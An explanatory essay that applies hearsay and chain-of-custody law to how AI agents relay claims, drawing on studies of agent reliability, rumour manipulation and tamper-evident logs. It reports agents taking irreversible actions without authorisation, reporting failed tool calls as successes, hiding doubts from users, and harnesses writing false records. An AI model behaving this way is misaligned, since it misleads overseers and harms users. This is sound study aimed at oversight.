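A's sentence "the refund tests passed" is not hearsay under the text of Rule 801, because A is not a person and no programmer or operator asserted that these tests passed on this occasion. The reasoning in *Washington* seems to apply directly. In a submission for a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, one lawyer asked whether the rules should redefine "declarant", the person who makes a statement, to include AI. The question suggests that the present definition does not include it.

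The other answer depends on why the courts accepted machine output. The Fourth Circuit described output that comes mainly from mechanical measurement or well-accepted scientific or mathematical techniques. A model that writes "the tests passed" is summarizing text, which may include the test program's output, rather than measuring anything. In a Seventh Circuit opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the court distinguished a laboratory's raw blood-sugar readings from a physician's conclusion that the patient has diabetes. Only the conclusion counted as testimony. A's summary looks more like the diagnosis, because producing it required interpreting the results.

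A US court will probably have to start from the text, and so from the first answer. B should use the second, because A's message can be wrong in all the same ways even if it is called machine output. One of the propositions ComplexDiscovery sets out for debate is that the comfort of the machine-output rule "is smaller than it sounds."

For B, the practical distinction is between a tool's output and a model's account of it. Suppose B receives "41 passed, 0 failed" directly from the test server. That output is like the chromatograph's printout, and the main questions are whether the server works and whether it tested the right software. If A pastes the same line into a message, B has only A's word that a test program printed it, and a language model can imitate test output perfectly. Until B finds out where the line came from, it is in the same position as the judges with the unexplained tack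 on a map. They repeated the operation to find out, and B can often do the same by running the tests again.

Roth's distinction between a conduit and a source is useful here too. An email program is a conduit because it delivers the writer's own words. Automatic transcription is a harder case, since the software can get words wrong. A's harness acts as a conduit if it copies Alice's message unchanged, but if the model summarises her message, it can introduce its own errors. An agent may copy and summarise within one paragraph, and B can't tell which is which from the text alone.

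### The four dangers in agents

Perception fails when a tool shows an agent only part of the facts. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 16 tasks like the flight cancellation. Each agent had tools to search, open a record and take one irreversible action. In the critical runs, two records fitted the request equally well, so the right response was to ask which one was meant. The researchers changed only what the search revealed about the second record.

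In the study, 36 older models still acted in 20% of runs when the search listed both records, 54% when it showed one record and a count of two, and 79% when there was no sign of a second record. That last rate was almost exactly the same as when there was only one record. The newest models in the study (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) never acted when the search listed or counted the second record, but they acted in 93% to 100% of runs when there was no sign of it.

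These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because the older models' prompt described only their role. Adding one line that limited them to what the user had authorised cut the 54% to 9%. But the results with the newest models suggest that better models alone will not remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues attribute that failure to the tool, because its output looked like a complete list. An agent in this position could honestly report that it had cancelled Sophia Silva's reservation, and the wrong passenger might lose a flight.

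Agents can suffer something close to memory loss, though Roth writes that machines don't suffer it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the harness may drop or summarise the early steps. A summary that reads "ran refund tests, fixed two failures" does not record whether anyone ran the tests again after the fix. If the model later reports that the tests passed, it may be filling in what the summary left out.

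Wording is a danger because a short report hides the choices behind it, so it can mislead without containing a false sentence. "The tests passed" could cover the whole suite, or only the three tests that A thought relevant. Zhao and colleagues also found agents leaving out what the user most needed to know. In one version of the task, they told 13 of the older models that the action was reversible. Twelve acted despite a count of two, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of the runs in which they acted.

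An agent may also report something that never happened. Ghosh treats this as a known failure, in which a model reports a failed tool call as a success, but gives no rate for it. Ghosh's benchmark contains 712 false messages to test whether receivers can catch false claims, so their number doesn't measure how often agents make them. In 72 of the messages, the claim rested only on the agent's own report, and the system classed all 72 as unproven.

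B would need a rate specific to A and this kind of task, so the missing rate matters less than it may seem. A's operator can estimate the specific rate by comparing several hundred of A's reports with the test server's records. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) similarly suggests that a party could support unexplained machine-learning output with validation studies showing a low error rate. Roth warns that developers often run such studies under ideal conditions, while courts need the machines most in difficult cases. An agent that reports accurately on ten-minute jobs may report less accurately after six hours and a dozen failed tool calls.

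B can also cross-examine A to a limited extent. When Zhao and colleagues asked agents separately about the number of matching records, most could report it, including many that had gone ahead anyway. A specific question can therefore bring out a fact that the agent did not act on. B might ask which command A ran, on which version, and how many tests it included. The answers are still self-reports, but B can compare them with other records more easily than it can check "the tests passed".

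An amendment in the US Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, effective December 1, 2026, gives more weight to contradictions of this kind. Under the previous rule, a jury could treat a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as proof of what it asserted only if the witness had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. The amendment removes that limit, as the American Association for Justice's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024) described the proposal. The witness is in court and can be asked which version is true. B can ask A the same question, but it shouldn't assume that the second answer is the better one.

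### Does an admission of failure deserve more belief?

Most exceptions to the hearsay rule rely on circumstances that are supposed to make a statement trustworthy. The exception for business records relies largely on routine. Rule 804(b)(3) admits a statement against interest from someone who can't be called to testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's money or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that this covers only the damaging parts of a longer confession, because people mix truth with self-serving falsehood. In Colorado, a party offering such a statement has had to use factors intrinsic to the statement to show that it is trustworthy. In 2025, a state committee approved a change that would let judges consider outside factors too (Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025).

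A party's own statements are admissible for a different reason. Rule 801(d)(2) lets one side use the other side's statements against it, even if they seemed harmless or favourable when made. This is fair because a party can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The rule classifies these statements as "not hearsay". One judge quoted in a U.S. Courts document called that label "awkward" because the statements plainly fit the definition of hearsay.

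B can use that rule to decide whom to hold to a message, but not whether the message is true. If a supplier's agent writes that a delivery will be late, the shop can reasonably hold the supplier to that statement. ComplexDiscovery cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the airline's chatbot as a legal entity separate from the airline. But under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement cannot by itself establish that the speaker was authorised to make it. B should apply the same limit to a message that begins "I am writing on behalf of the supplier".

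The exception for statements against interest looks more promising as a guide to belief. It would suggest that B should believe A's report that the tests failed more readily than a report that they passed. The reason for trusting such statements from people doesn't apply to A, which has no money to lose and no fear of prison. But A's reports of failure would still be better evidence if its mistakes were mostly false reports of success. That is plausible for a model whose training rewarded it for appearing to finish tasks.

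For example, suppose A runs the tests 200 times and they pass 100 times. A reports 99 of the passes correctly and one as a failure. It reports 80 of the 100 failures correctly and 20 as passes. A's reports of success are then right 99 times out of 119, or 83%, and its reports of failure are right 80 times out of 81, or 99%.

The advantage depends on how often the tests pass. If they pass in 80% of runs and the error rates stay the same, both kinds of report are right about 95% of the time. An admission still shifts B's estimate much further, but B starts with a lower expectation that the tests failed.

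An operator has to measure whether real agents have such lopsided error rates. Older models' reluctance to disclose a doubtful match is some evidence that they do, although failing to mention a doubt is not the same as reporting a false success. That reluctance also means that B should infer little from the absence of an admission.

An admission doesn't make the claims around it more believable. The message "Two tests failed, but I fixed the cause and everything now works" contains a believable admission and an ordinary report of success. Following *Williamson*, B should assess them separately.

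B should also consider what the admission would lead it to do. If A reports that the tests failed, B can hold the refund, and a mistake would only delay the payment. If A reports that the first refund failed and asks B to send it again, the admission is a reason to pay out money. A dishonest customer could have planted that message in the comment field of order 81. B can stop a payment based on A's report alone, but before sending a second one it should check with the payment server what happened to the first.

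## How much does a claim lose when other agents repeat it?

A may never have seen the refund tests. Suppose a testing agent ran them and told an orchestrator, the orchestrator told A, and A told B. The orchestrator and A are relays because they pass on a claim they did not establish themselves. A's message can still read "the refund tests passed", just as it would if A had run them.

### First-hand knowledge

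Under Rule 602, a witness may testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. According to the drafters' note in the United States Code's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, the witness must have had an opportunity to observe the fact and must actually have observed it. A driver who was at the junction but was looking at the radio can't testify that the van ran the red light. The comment in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 602. Lack of Personal Knowledge* calls this a fundamental principle and exempts only expert witnesses. The test is easy to pass, though, because the witness's own testimony can be enough.

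Someone who heard the neighbour describe the van has first-hand knowledge only of what the neighbour said. If that person repeats the neighbour's words in court to prove that the light was red, the words are hearsay. Even if an exception lets them in, the neighbour must have seen the van, because the main hearsay exceptions do not remove the need for first-hand knowledge, according to the drafters' notes printed by the U.S. Government Publishing Office. The statement or its circumstances may show that the speaker had this knowledge, but courts have hesitated to rely on the statement alone when the speaker is an unidentified bystander.

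A message that names no source is much like the bystander's remark. B can ask A which agent established the claim, and whether A heard it directly from that agent. The name of the last teller is not enough, as Jiao and colleagues discovered by accident while building LaunderBench, their test of how models handle repeated claims. An early prompt asked models to label a claim "told" if a specific named person had passed it on. The models gave that label even to claims that had passed through several people, because each claim had a named teller. The researchers had to rewrite the definition to ask whether the teller had witnessed the event. A log field that contains only "source: orchestrator" also names the last teller without showing whether it witnessed the event.

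Rule 805 admits a statement that contains another statement if each falls under an exception to the hearsay rule. In the drafters' example, a hospital record gives a patient's age, which his wife supplied. The record would qualify as a routine business record, except that the wife was not acting in the routine of the hospital's business. Her statement needs its own exception, and it has one if she made it for the purposes of diagnosis or treatment. The comment in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805* adds that either statement may also be admitted because it is not hearsay at all. If a clerk reports that Alice wrote "I approve refunds up to $200", Alice's words grant permission rather than describe it, so only the clerk's report needs an exception.

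Under Rule 806, the other side may attack the credibility of an absent speaker as if that speaker had testified. B likewise needs the error record of every agent in the chain, because A's good record does not make up for a careless testing agent.

The commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay*, a rule identical to the federal one, argues that a statement is as trustworthy as single-level hearsay if every level meets an exception. That may be a workable rule for admitting evidence, but it is wrong about trustworthiness because errors can accumulate across links. A chain can be too unreliable even when each link is good enough on its own, and Rule 805 sets no limit on the number of links.

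### What each step costs

Take a claim that is either true or false, such as "the refund tests passed". Suppose that each reporting step independently reverses it with probability *e*. The testing agent's own report is the first step, the orchestrator's is the second and A's is the third. Write pₙ for the chance that the *n*th report is right. The next report is right if the last one was right and the relay copied it correctly, or if the last one was wrong and a new error happened to reverse it back:

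pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₙ + e(1 − pₙ)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives pₙ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(pₙ − ½). Each step therefore shrinks the report's advantage over a coin toss by the factor 1 − 2e. The chain begins at the event itself, where p₀ = 1, so

pₙ = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2

With an error rate of 5%, the factor is 0.9. The table also gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that B receives the report "passed" if the tests passed, divided by the probability that B receives it if they failed. B multiplies its prior odds by this ratio. If the prior odds were even, the chance that the claim is true equals the chance that the report is right. The last column gives the chance that the claim is true after B receives the report, if only one such claim in ten is true to begin with.

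| Reporting steps | Chance the report is right | Likelihood ratio | Chance the claim is true, if 10% beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.905 | about 9.5 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.8645 | about 6.4 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.674 | about 2.1 | 19% |

When B receives the third report, the claim is more likely false than true if passes are rare, even though every agent in the chain is right 95% of the time. Whether B should act on a likelihood ratio of 6.4 depends on how much a wrong refund would cost.

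When agents have different error rates, each has its own factor, and the factors multiply. An agent that guesses has an error rate of one half and a factor of zero, so the claim it passes on is no longer evidence, however accurate the later agents are.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, which is often false. Suppose each step turns "failed" into "passed" 10% of the time and never does the reverse. After three steps, a failed run is reported as a pass 27% of the time. The likelihood ratio for "passed" drops from 10 after one step to 3.7 after three, while a report of failure is still conclusive. The formula also assumes that two errors can cancel, which rarely happens with a sum of money. If one relay changes $120 to $210, the next is unlikely to change it back. For such claims, the chance that the report is right is close to (1 − e)ⁿ, or about 60% after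 ten steps if e is 5%.

A relay that summarises a message acts somewhat like an interpreter. Rule 604 requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear to make a true translation, but a relay normally offers B no equivalent. (A relay that rewords an approval can also change what it permits, which is a separate problem.) The harness can avoid most of the loss by forwarding the testing agent's text unchanged, since software that copies text makes few errors. B can also ask the testing agent directly.

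### Five reports, or one report five times

Suppose B hears from five agents that the tests passed. If each of them ran the tests and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply, and five ratios of 19 give about 2.5 million. If one agent ran the tests and the other four are repeating its report, the ratio stays at 19. B may receive exactly the same five messages in both cases.

Repeated copies of a report have some value. A single relayed copy of the testing agent's report has a ratio of about 9.5. If five relays each heard the report separately, err independently and all agree, the ratio returns to almost exactly 19, because five relays would hardly ever all reverse the same report. Their agreement leaves little doubt about what the testing agent said, but it can't raise the ratio above the original report's 19.

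Copies of one model fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose five agents running on the same model each read the same test log for themselves. In 4% of cases, something in the log misleads every copy in the same way. Each copy also makes a few independent errors, which bring its total error rate to 5%. Taken alone, each still has a ratio of 19. But if all five agree that the tests passed, the ratio is only about 23, because all five would also report a pass in about 4% of the failures. Adding more copies could not raise it above 24. These figures are invented, and an operator would have to measure how often the copies err together. A different model may help if different things mislead it. Running the tests again would remove the dependence on that log.

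Federal Rule of Evidence 615 helps keep witnesses independent by letting a party have most of them sent out of the courtroom while others testify. The judge can also forbid anyone to tell them what the others said. An operator who wants several agents to check a result can likewise give each one the raw log and withhold the others' conclusions. Rule 403 also lets a judge exclude evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger of needlessly presenting cumulative evidence. B has more reason to worry about counting the same report twice than about wasting time.

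Researchers on networks of software agents encountered this problem long before language models. *Probabilistic Multiagent Systems and the Rumor Problem* (Langevin and Valtorta, 2008) uses an analogy from earlier work, in which guests at a very large dinner table can talk only to their neighbours. The host tells a rumour to the guests on either side, and it travels both ways around the table until the guest opposite hears it from two people who seem to be independent.

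In Langevin and Valtorta's main example, one sensor sends a reading to two observers, and each observer sends a conclusion to a supervisor. Both conclusions incorporate the reading, so if the supervisor combines them as though they were independent, it counts the reading twice, and a likelihood ratio of 19 becomes 361. Each additional route from the sensor makes the error worse. Langevin and Valtorta propose finding every separate route by which a reading can reach an agent and sending the reading along with each conclusion on those routes, so that the receiver can divide out the extra copies.

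To find the routes, B needs a map of which agents send messages to which. A company might have such a map for its own agents, but B is unlikely to have one that covers a supplier's agents. A simpler partial remedy is for each report to include the identifier of the test run it relies on, so that B can count two reports of run 4417 as one.

In circular reporting, a repetition of a claim is mistaken for independent evidence of it. Suppose agent A writes "refund tests passed" in the notes on order 81. Another agent reads the notes and puts the claim in a daily summary. Later, A reads the summary and tells agent B that a second source confirms the result. No agent has lied, but the only evidence is still whatever A had when it wrote the note.

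### Do models notice a shared source?

LaunderBench tests whether models mistake repetition for corroboration. In Jiao and colleagues' opening example, several web pages give 1204 as the founding year of a town called Veramoor. The pages cite one another, and the date traces back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. An agent that reports the date as "widely documented" has counted the pages without checking where the date came from.

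The researchers built 100 scenarios of this kind in 20 subject areas, from rainfall records to the rules of traditional games. Each has five pages about an invented person, place or thing, so a model can't answer from memory. In some scenarios the pages cite one another in a single chain, in others they all cite the origin directly, and in the rest two apparently separate chains lead back to the same origin. The models generally did worst on the single chains. Ninety-six scenarios have a matched control in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. A model that doubts everything would do well on the weak claims but badly on the controls.

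Twelve models answered the questions in mid-2026. A judge model then classified each answer by whether it presented the claim as established. The middle columns of the table show how often answers did so for the weak claims and for the controls. The last two columns come from a further test of citation links, described below.

| Model | Weak claims called established | Controls called established | Link test: one shared origin | Link test: two origins |
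|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
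| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Seven models accepted between 29% and 96% of the weak claims as established, and five accepted between 0% and 5%. Those five accepted most of the controls, so caution alone doesn't explain their low rates. Sonnet scored lower on the controls partly because it objected to the placeholder web addresses in 13 of them. Among the six models with the highest rates, 79% of the answers that called a claim established cited agreement between sources. When a page carried an editor's note that the claim was unverified and came from one unsupported source, no model accepted more than 4% of the claims.

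A model that rarely accepted the weak claims may have followed the citations, or it may only have noticed the forum writer admitting to a guess. To separate these explanations, Jiao and colleagues wrote a link test with 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral style. The two versions of a pair differ only in two citations, which determine whether the pages rest on one origin or two. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded decisively to this change. Haiku had almost never accepted a weak claim in the main test, but here it accepted 68% of the claims with a single origin, so it had apparently been reacting to the origin's wording.

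This matters for B because a weak source seldom says that it is weak. A testing agent that misread a log will write "the tests passed" in the same neutral style as one that read it correctly. A receiving agent that judges repeated claims well only when the source admits its weakness has little protection when other agents repeat the error.

### What a summary leaves out

The models in the main test could read all five pages. B usually gets only another agent's summary, so Jiao and colleagues also tested models working from a summary. A model read the pages, wrote a briefing and separately labelled the claim's origin. The same model then answered the question from the briefing alone.

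GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 weak claims when asked directly. But when only its written summary was passed on, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's label to the summary cut this to 3, so the summary alone did not convey a weakness that the model could identify. Labels helped GPT-4o-mini much less, since it had labelled only 23 claims correctly. With its labels attached, it still called 73 established.

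The researchers then used labels from Opus, which had marked all 100 weak claims correctly. Four OpenAI models that received these labels called none of 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 controls. A plain English sentence worked as well as a structured data field, as long as software inserted it and no model could reword it. When the researchers instead told the summarising model to state how the claim was supported, the answering models again accepted no weak claims, but they failed to accept 40 of the 384 controls because the summaries added unnecessary doubts.

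The receiving models followed the label. In another run, a deliberately weak labeller wrongly marked 41 of the weak claims as independently supported. The models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label, and in none of the 236 with a correct one. The label is itself a self-report, so B needs to know which agent wrote it and how often that agent labels claims correctly.

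LaunderBench is limited as evidence about working agents. Its claims are fictional and every citation is visible, while a real system must often work out who copied whom from dates and similar wording. Each handoff carried a single claim. The judge was a model, although two stronger judges agreed with it on about 98% of decisions and a blinded human audit supported the distinction it drew. All twelve models are older than the newest ones in Zhao and colleagues' study of flight cancellations. The benchmark also uses "hearsay" in a different sense from the legal one.

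### Agreement on something nobody reported

In LaunderBench, someone at the start of the trail did make the claim, but agents can also agree on a claim that none of their sources contains. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such agreement deliberately in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They took 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter, including the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and the Sydney café siege. For each rumour, one agent wrote a suggestive account from truthful material, and a second cut it into short posts and chose their order. A third checked the posts against the sources and scored how strongly they suggested the rumour, and the first two revised their work until the score was high enough. No post could present the rumour as an established fact.

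The agent under test first read the posts without knowing the rumour, then reported its conclusions and its confidence in them. The researchers then asked whether the posts supported the rumour. In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, though no post gave the order of the deaths. In another case, the agent turned a count of 13 people into 13 hostages.

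Hu and colleagues ran this test five times for each rumour on each of 14 models. Twelve models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. The average acceptance rate was 74.4% for the commercial models and 70.3% for the open-weight ones. A majority vote among the five runs still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge model that read the posts and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

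Voting failed, unsurprisingly, because a vote corrects errors only if each voter is right more often than wrong. If five independent voters each accept a false claim 70% of the time, the majority will accept it 84% of the time. Here the votes failed about as often as single runs, which suggests that the runs tended to fail on the same rumours, as one would expect from copies of one model reading the same posts.

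The rates don't measure how often agents accept rumours in ordinary use. An adversary had optimised the posts, and some of the rumours were unverified rather than false. The models were also fairly old or small, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku among the stronger ones. The study followed the reports through only one further step, to the vote or the judge.

In a separate analysis of six open-weight models, the researchers looked for the post that most raised belief in the rumour. Deleting it reversed the agent's acceptance in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% when they deleted a random post. But influential posts looked much the same when they gave good evidence for a true claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, also distinguishes what influenced a conclusion from what supports it. A log can show that A read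 a message before deciding without showing that the message supports the decision.

Hu and colleagues therefore tried checking support directly. Their monitor checks whether each post, if accurate, would establish the claim by itself. It warns the agent when the posts as a whole favour a claim but no single post establishes it. In tests on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, four models made correct decisions 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points more often with the monitor. Part of the gain may have come from the option to answer "uncertain", which the models had only with the monitor. The monitor also found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims, so it would probably have warned about most of them.

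B can use a simpler version of this check. Suppose A reports that Alice approved the refund, based on three true messages: Alice opened order 81, she wrote "looks fine" in the same conversation, and the shop raised her refund limit to $200 that morning. Five copies of A might all conclude from these messages that she approved it. B can ask A to quote the message in which she approved it.

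## What do chain of custody and tamper-evident logs prove?

A could support its report on the refund tests by showing B the log of its run. B would need to know whether the log recorded the run accurately and whether anyone had altered it since. Courts face the same two questions about physical evidence, for example when police say that a bag of white powder is the one they took from the defendant and that a laboratory found cocaine in it.

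### Following an object from hand to hand

Giannelli's *Chain of Custody and the Identification of Real Evidence* (1983) describes two ways to show that an object in court is the one from the case. If the object is distinctive, a witness can recognise it. In one burglary case, a police officer identified the leather top of a button by the picture of a whale on it. A party needs a chain of custody if the object is not distinctive, or if its condition or a later test matters. For example, an officer's initials on a bottle of urine identify the bottle, but they don't show that the laboratory tested that bottle.

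Drugs usually need a chain of custody because they are interchangeable. *Chain of Custody*, a model jury instruction from the New York State Unified Court System, explains that someone could replace such an item or change its condition. The party offering the drugs therefore has to show that they are the same drugs, in substantially the same condition.

In North Carolina, prosecutors can use signed statements to prove each handover in the chain of custody for a forensic test if the defendant does not object after notice. According to the UNC School of Government's *Real Evidence* (2024), each person in the chain states that they delivered the item described to the next person on or about a given date. Giannelli notes that the chain generally covers people who held the item, not everyone who could have had access to it. For drugs, the chain has to run only from the seizure to the laboratory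 test, because the test result is what matters at trial. An unbroken seal can sometimes make up for a missing witness's testimony. One court admitted heroin as evidence although the chief chemist, who had received the envelope and passed it on, never testified. The seal was still unbroken when the next chemist received the envelope.

In *People v Baez*, a New York case, a bag fell from a driver's jacket during an arrest and he stamped on it. Officer Lin testified that the bag had torn, so she tied it inside a latex glove, put the glove in an envelope, left the envelope on a desk at the police station and went back on patrol. Her partner found it early the next morning, photographed and weighed the contents, and sealed them. The criminologist who opened the sealed package three days later noticed no tear in any bag. She found 5.5 grams of cocaine, while the police paperwork listed nine grams.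 The partner had weighed everything in its packaging on an uncalibrated scale.

In *People v Baez*, Cannataro (2024) wrote for the state's highest court that the trial judge had properly admitted the drugs. The gap in custody lasted a few hours, and the envelope stayed in a police station, where Lin had said it would be. The discrepancies affected only how much weight the evidence deserved. The dissenting judge found it inexplicable that a bag torn badly enough to spill its contents had reached the laboratory intact. In her view, the majority had treated a question of admissibility as one of weight.

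Federal courts also usually treat gaps as a matter of weight. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that prosecutors don't have to call everyone who handled the evidence. Prosecutors decide which steps are important enough to prove, and the defence can attack the rest. Courts often presume that officials handled evidence properly unless something suggests otherwise. Giannelli cites judges who criticised using this presumption once a defendant has seriously challenged the evidence. B has no similar reason to presume that A's operator handled a log properly.

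A log is even easier to swap than white powder, because "41 passed, 0 failed" looks the same whoever typed it. But a hash makes a log distinctive. If B has a hash that a trusted party took when the run ended, it can recognise the log as surely as the officer recognised the whale, however many strangers carried it in between. (US Rule 902(14) relies on this kind of matching to authenticate copies of data.)

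### A good chain can carry a false result

The certificates in *Melendez-Diaz* came from a Massachusetts state laboratory. The state closed the laboratory's drug unit in August 2012 because of a chemist, Annie Dookhan. According to an internal inquiry by the Massachusetts Department of Public Health, Dookhan had forged chain-of-custody documents for 90 drug samples. She also admitted to "dry-labbing", or reporting results without running the tests, according to midpage's summary of *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017). In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions because of her misconduct, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General.

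A chain of custody supports the claim that nobody has swapped or changed an item since it was collected. It does not show that the record was true at collection. Forged custody papers are a defect in the chain, but a laboratory can dry-lab a sample, reporting a false result without testing it, even if the sample travels from the police and back under unbroken seals and every signature is genuine. Likewise, if A's harness logs "41 passed, 0 failed" when no tests ran, the entry is false even if nobody alters the log afterwards.

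### How software makes a log hard to change

Suppose A's log has four entries:

1. Fetched order 81.
2. Ran the refund tests: 39 passed, 2 failed.
3. Ran the refund tests: 41 passed, 0 failed.
4. Sent B a refund request for $120.

In a hash chain, the harness stores the hash of each entry inside the next one. Entry 4 contains the hash of entry 3, and entry 3 contains the hash of entry 2, so the hash of the last entry depends on the whole log. If B kept that last hash and someone later deletes the failed run, B can recompute the chain and see that the last hash no longer matches the one it kept.

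But if B has no earlier hash to compare, anyone who controls the log can delete entry 2, recompute the hashes after it almost instantly, and present a valid chain. A signature on the last hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not A's harness if it holds the key. Deleting entries from the end also leaves a valid chain.

To check a single entry against the last hash, B also needs every later entry, which could mean a million entries, some of them private. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. Real hashes are very long, so suppose the four entries have the hashes 17, 42, 58 and 93. To combine two hashes in this example, the program adds three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeps the last two digits.

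| What the program combines | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345 | 45 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 58 + 7 × 93 = 825 | 25 |
| The two results (root) | 3 × 45 + 7 × 25 = 310 | 10 |

Suppose B already has the root, 10, from a source it trusts. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, A sends B the entry and two numbers, 93 and 45. These two numbers are the inclusion proof. B hashes the entry and gets 58, combines 58 with 93 to get 25, and combines 45 with 25 to get 10. If A had changed the entry so that its hash was 59, B would have got 28 and then 31. B never sees the other three entries. The proof for one entry among a million needs only about 20 hashes. (With this toy formula, unlike a real hash function, A could work backwards to find numbers that give 10.)

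B still needs to get the root, which the log's operator usually publishes in a checkpoint, a short signed statement of the log's root and number of entries. A checkpoint commits the operator to one version of the log. If the operator signs two different roots for four entries, anyone who holds both checkpoints can prove the contradiction.

The operator may be able to keep anyone from comparing the two checkpoints, though, by showing B a log in which entry 2 is a pass and showing an auditor the log with the failure, each with its own valid checkpoint. A witness prevents this. It is a separate party that remembers the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log and countersigns a new one only if the new log extends the old one.

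For example, the witness may have countersigned A's log when it had two entries and the root was 45. For the four-entry log, the operator sends the new root, 10, and the number 25. The witness combines 45 with 25 and gets 10, which shows that the first two entries have not changed. With a real hash function, an operator who had rewritten entry 2 could not find a number that combines with 45 to give the new root. An honest witness therefore never countersigns two conflicting histories, and every reader who insists on its countersignature sees the same log. B can require several witnesses in case one is dishonest. Witnesses don't have to read the entries, so a countersignature is not evidence that the entries are true.

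Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built most of this for agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their recorder chains an agent's actions, groups them into Merkle trees, and posts the roots to a public blockchain. They recommend the blockchain for companies that have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the roots. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, with no false alarms. Posting the roots for 100,000 actions cost $2.30. They explicitly do not aim for completeness, since the recorder protects only the actions that reach it. It also can't guarantee the truth of anything written after an attacker takes over the machine.

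### Testing logs that were false from the start

Most agent systems lack even this much protection. In *Hearsay*, a benchmark published in September 2026, Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. Three kept an append-only log, but the software that ran the agent also wrote the log, so an outsider could not check it without trusting that software. The other thirteen kept no such record. A language model made these judgements, and a second model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, but the human reviewers did not check this property. Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they surveyed.

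Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would help. They added one to aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified on all 28 runs, because the harness computed the hashes from the false text and nobody changed the text afterwards.

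Records can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected replies missing from 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5. Everything in these records was true, but a reader could not have seen that anything was missing. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

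For the main benchmark, the five harnesses worked on fourteen short coding tasks. Eight recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from an established coding test. Claude Sonnet 5 drove the first 140 runs. Three models then read the records, identified what had gone wrong in the code, and quoted the passages they relied on. They also labelled whether anything besides the agent's own words supported each quotation. A mechanical rule labelled the same quotations by who had written them. In a separate test, the researchers altered one place in each of 115 records and asked readers whether each copy was genuine.

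| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations with support beyond the agent's words | Overstatement of that support | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 18 points | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 55 points | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 46 points | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

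The models were good at finding the fault, but all three overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated, even under a lenient rule that counted any tool output the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% of their quotations came from material written outside the harness.

The models' judgments about whether a record had been altered were not much help either. A flag from Sonnet raised the odds of alteration about tenfold, but a pass lowered them only by about half. Gemini caught more alterations but also flagged two in five unaltered records. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not tell the altered copy from the original side by side. Cruder changes would presumably be easier to spot, and newer models may do better.

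Dai and colleagues got much better results by running a separate program that logged everything passing between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. Simple rules then compared this log with the harness's own record. Entries missing from the record were omissions, while those found only in the record were additions or rewrites.
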